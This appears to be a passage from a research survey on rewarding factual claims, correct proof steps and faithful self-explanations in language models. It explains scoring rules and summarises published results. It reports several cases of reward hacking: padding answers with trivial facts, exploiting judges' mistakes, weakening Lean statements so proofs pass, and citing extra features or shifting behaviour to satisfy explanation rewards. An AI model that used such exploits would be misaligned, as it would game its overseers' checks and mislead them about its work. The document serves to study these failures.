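The judge that checks every claim belongs with the first row, since both compare an explanation with the source text.

| Signal | What it is computed from | Can a false claim raise it? | Effect on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for names and numbers in the source | The explanation and the source text | Yes, if it contains a name or number from the source | Matches rose from 12% to 42% on one model |
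| Flow-NLA's denoising reward | The explanation, the activation and noisy copies of it | Yes, if it helps the reconstructor rule out other activations | Unsupported claims were 8.5 to 17 points lower on three models, but still 61% to 73% of the total |
| Reward for clauses that affect the reconstruction | The explanation and its reconstruction | Yes, if the reconstructor relies on it | Not measured directly; the share of claims that the reconstruction relied on did not clearly change |
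| RECAP | The target model's activations, its text predictions and the chosen facts | No, but the NLA still trains on reconstruction, which a false claim can improve | Claims about chosen facts were almost all true in template stories; 44% were true on Pythia-160M, up from 6% |

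## Rewarding true claims and correct steps in language models

Bazzani and Mossing had a judge check an NLA's claims against the source text. Researchers have used this kind of check for longer on ordinary answers, where the source is an encyclopedia or a web search. *FActScore* (2023) is an early example. A language model splits a long answer, such as a biography, into statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker looks for support for each statement in the source. The score is

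score = statements that the source supports / all statements in the answer

FActScore measures claim accuracy, counting a claim as true if the source supports it. The paper warns that the score ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by stating fewer facts or declining to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, points out that the score also treats every fact as equally important, so "Jungjong was a king" counts as much as the year his reign began.

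### What different scoring rules pay for

Suppose a model could answer a question with any of three texts. Text A makes ten claims, six of them true. Text B makes three claims, all true. Text C makes one true claim.

| Scoring rule | Text A | Text B | Text C | Adding a claim to B pays if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Never pays |
| F1 with a target of 8 true claims | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 27% |
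| One point if true, minus two if false | −2 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never pays |

B and C get the same score for accuracy, but a model can't determine in advance with certainty which claims are true. If it assigns a 90% probability to each claim in B and 99% to the one in C, the expected accuracy is 0.90 for B and 0.99 for C. A reward for accuracy alone therefore favours a single safe claim.

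The F1 score counteracts this by also rewarding recall, here the number of true claims divided by a target, up to a maximum of 1. For a text with *S* true claims out of *T* and a target of *K*,

F1 = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

as long as *S* is no larger than *K*. Text A gets 12/18 and text B gets 6/11, so this rule prefers the text that is 40% false. Below the target, another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is above *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current F1. A claim therefore never needs better than even odds to be worth adding.

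A penalty for false claims allows a stricter threshold for including a claim. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses two, a claim with probability *p* of being true earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. In general, a penalty of *c* points puts the threshold at *c*/(1 + *c*), so a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in test instructions so that a model can tell when to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a threshold given in the prompt, because a penalty fixed during training would impose the same risk tolerance on every user.

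A threshold doesn't prevent vagueness. Suppose a model is 70% sure that Jungjong's reign began in 1506 and 99% sure that it began in the 16th century. With a penalty of 2, the exact year earns 0.10 points on average and the century 0.97. Both claims raise its score on average, but if the model has room for only one, the vague one scores higher. It could also earn three points by writing that Jungjong was a man, that he was Korean and that he was a king. None of the rules in the table accounts for how informative a claim is.

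### Training on the truth of each claim

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim checking as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts the claims that someone could verify and looks for evidence through a web search. It originally took about two minutes per answer, and they reduced this to under five seconds by running many checks at once. Their reward is

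reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*W*

where *S* is the number of supported claims out of *T*. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance, with weights λ and μ. The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
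|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

By the first two measures, rewarding accuracy and detail worked best. But the answers contained more general facts that had little to do with the question, and another judge, GPT-4o, preferred them less often. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the accuracy reward raised the preference rate by 11 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2.

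The accuracy reward did not make answers shorter here, probably because of the 1 in its denominator. An answer with one true claim scores 1/2, while an answer with ten scores 10/11, so the formula also rewards detail.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared a graded VeriScore reward with an all-or-nothing one. With the graded reward, Qwen3-8B tended to give irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. The all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the answer and the documents it retrieved, left the win rate almost unchanged at 53.9%. With this reward, the model mostly removed false claims from its biographies, as the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8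 to 8.6.

An all-or-nothing reward never increases when an answer includes an extra claim, so something else has to keep the answers informative. In this case, a penalty for drifting from the original model did so. When the researchers weakened this penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Their verifier also checked only for contradictions, so a false claim didn't lower the reward if the retrieved documents didn't mention its subject.

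Another way to prevent short answers is to list in advance what a good answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote such a list for each question and trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Score for covering the listed points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
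| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The mixed reward improved both support and coverage over the original model, but improved each less than rewarding that quality alone did. The trade-off was smaller on a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Rewarding support alone brought the share of fully supported answers to 51.2% but lowered coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. Rewarding an equal mixture of support and coverage brought that share to 49.9% and raised coverage to 0.457.

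In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a rule like the penalty in the first table. A true claim adds 0.4 points and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Before applying this reward, they trained the model to attach a confidence level to each claim. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on another set of long answers. They also tried giving nothing for a true claim and subtracting a full point for a false one. The model became too cautious and included fewer relevant facts, as one might expect when no claim can raise the reward.

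### Doubts about the reported gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five such methods on the same base model and found almost no improvement over the untrained model. They gave the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues only a tenth of its original training, so their result doesn't refute the published one.

The results for FAITH, one of the five methods, show that accuracy alone can be misleading. FAITH rewards short answers, and its biographies contained an average of only 0.6 claims. Of all the models tested, it had the highest accuracy on biographies, 37.4%, but by far the lowest F1.

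Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that wrote long answers. The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tended to rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with its relevance term included. That term affected the total much less than the accuracy term did.

The choice of source also mattered more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, accuracy fell by about 20 points. They also labelled 300 claims by hand, and where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on this checker would therefore penalize many true claims, which could push a model towards facts that are easy to look up.

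### Judging the steps of a solution

A model rewarded for its final answer to a math problem loses no reward for wrong steps if the answer is right, as in the cases described earlier. To reward the steps, researchers need judgments of individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a model on such judgments from humans. Their dataset, PRM800K, required about 800,000 of them, according to *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

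Proofs usually have no final answer to compare with a key, so a reward has to come from the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that writes a review of a proof and gives it a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was

1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|

This reward had the same weakness as an NLA's reconstruction score. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark, even if it invented the flaws it listed.

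The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks remained as accurate as before, so measuring only the accuracy of the marks would have missed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier also produced these quality scores, and the verifier may partly have learned to get high scores from it.

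They then trained a model to write proofs and review its own work, with the reward

0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-review

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. It receives 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate review. Admitting a mistake therefore increases the model's reward, but fixing the mistake increases it more.

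### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

Lean, the computer proof checker described earlier, can replace some of the human judgments. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write proofs in which each sentence came with a step in Lean. They labelled every sentence before the first Lean failure as correct and every sentence from that point on as incorrect. This gave them 152,005 labelled steps without human annotators. They used these steps to train a verifier that reads only ordinary prose.

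On the paper's own benchmark, the verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K and 48.2% for the untrained model. It also did better than the PRM800K version on three of four outside benchmarks.

These labels don't quite match "true" and "false". In the solution about the baker's rolls, only the last of the three steps is true, but this method would label all three incorrect because the last one follows a mistake. A step can also fail in Lean because of a problem with the formal code. The researchers tried to remove such cases, but when another model examined 60 steps labelled as containing the two most common mathematical errors, it judged 26 sound.

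### Persuading the judge

When a judge determines the reward, training can exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a judge that decided whether each answer met a list of criteria. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference models 76% to 82% of the time, and another, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. The stronger judge reduced the exploitation but did not end it. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria for which the stronger judge newly gave credit during training. This share didn't rise over time, so the model was getting some undeserved credit without becoming steadily better at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

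Judges also tend to prefer detailed explanations, whether or not they are correct. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests this by adding comments to false proofs that defend the faulty reasoning. A judge that relies on the comments may accept a proof it would otherwise have rejected. If the judge supplies the reward, training could favour persuasive comments over better proofs.

### Proof checkers and the intended statement

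Lean checks only the formal steps of a proof, so comments can't affect whether it accepts the proof. A model rewarded for accepted proofs therefore gets nothing for a proof with one false step. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trains a model to write its reasoning in a structured form, and a formal prover checks each step and supplies the reward. The method covers only first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some".

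A proof checker doesn't know which statement the user wanted to prove. If someone translates the baker's problem with five trays instead of four, Lean will accept a proof that 42 rolls are left. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from analysis, the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. The paper compares three plausible translations into Lean:

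| Translation | Problem | Can Lean accept a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The set is compact and not empty | None | Yes |
| The set is compact | False for the empty set, which has no point where a maximum could occur | No |
| For every point, some point has a value at least as high | Trivially true, since one can choose the same point | Yes |

A reward for accepted proofs would be the same for the first and third translations, but the third is far easier to prove. In the paper's pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

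Other translations leave out most of the content. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes files that Lean accepted even though they were empty, omitted half of the theorem, or defined a mathematical term as "True". *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tells its translating model that this kind of mistake is the main failure of machine translation into Lean, and that it should leave a proof open if it can't prove the honest statement: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." In Lean, "sorry" marks a missing proof.

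Sometimes the original statement is wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as printed or had lost necessary context. A faithful translation of a false statement can't have a valid proof, so a model rewarded for accepted proofs could earn the reward only by changing the statement.

Programs can search for counterexamples to a formal statement and for statements that are true only because their conditions are never met. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses such checks but notes that finding many defects still requires understanding what the statement means. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore asks a model judge whether a Lean statement matches the original step, including its objects and the direction of any implication. Lean can then guarantee that the proof is correct, but whether it proves the original claim again depends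 on a judge.

### When the true reasons are known

To train a model to describe truthfully how it reached an answer, researchers need a record of the true reasons. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a simpler task in which a program could list the reasons exactly. In this task, rules decide whether to allow a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's level of authorization. The program finds every minimal set of features that determines the decision.

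A 4-billion-parameter model then explained these decisions. Its true score was an F1 score, which fell when it cited irrelevant features or left out relevant ones. The researchers trained the model with several rewards and calculated the true score each time.

| Reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.731 |
| Exact score, average of two runs | 0.871 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
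| Sufficiency of the cited features, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Score from a model judge | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the training reward was 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features than mattered. Suppose three features decide a case and the model cites those three and five others. The eight features are sufficient, so the reward is 1. But only three of them are relevant, so precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.55. The case may have all eight features, but the claim that the other five helped decide it is false.

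In ten further runs with different models and settings, the sufficiency reward always gave a lower true score than the exact reward, though in three of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The differences ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, so the size evidently depends on details the researchers couldn't identify. The model judge did little or no harm here because, although it sometimes gave the wrong score, it usually ranked explanations in the right order, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking.

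### Training models to explain themselves

No program can list the true reasons for a language model's answer in this way. Researchers can instead change something inside the model or in its input, observe the effect, and train the model to give explanations that agree with what they observed.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of existing interpretability methods to train models to describe what their features encode, how their internal activations affect their outputs, and which input tokens influenced an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. Training a model to explain itself usually worked better than training another model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass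 in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also uses interventions to train models to report on themselves.

Explanations from a model trained this way can only be as reliable as the method that supplied the examples. If the method labels a feature "belt" when it responds to "under someone's belt", the model gets a lower error for repeating the mistake. Experiments on the model itself are a better standard, though they have the limits described earlier for feature labels.

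Arunkumar and colleagues describe two other studies, both from 2026, that use the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought if it helps a second model predict how the first will answer an altered question. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov found that training on preferences made explanations less faithful, so they gave the reward model information about which parts of the input had caused the answer.

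A false explanation can earn such a reward, depending on which changes the researchers test. Suppose a model answers A without a hint but chooses any option that somebody recommends. A Stanford professor recommends D, and the model answers D. The model could truthfully explain that it follows any recommendation, or falsely explain that it follows only Stanford professors' recommendations.

| Change to the prompt | Model's answer | Prediction from the true explanation | Prediction from the false explanation |
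|---|---|---|---|
| The professor recommends B | B | B | B |
| A stranger recommends B | B | B | A |

If training only changes which option the professor recommends, both explanations earn the full reward. Adding cases with strangers exposes the false one, but researchers have to think of that test, and a model's explanation may contain many claims that no test covers. Karvonen and colleagues showed that these gaps matter when they trained models to explain themselves, because the models' confident claims about changed inputs were often wrong.

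The model can also raise this reward by changing its behaviour. If it learns during training to ignore strangers, the claim that it trusts only Stanford professors becomes true, and the simulator's predictions improve. Researchers who want to explain the original model would need to keep its answers fixed while they train the explanations, or check afterwards that its behaviour hasn't changed.
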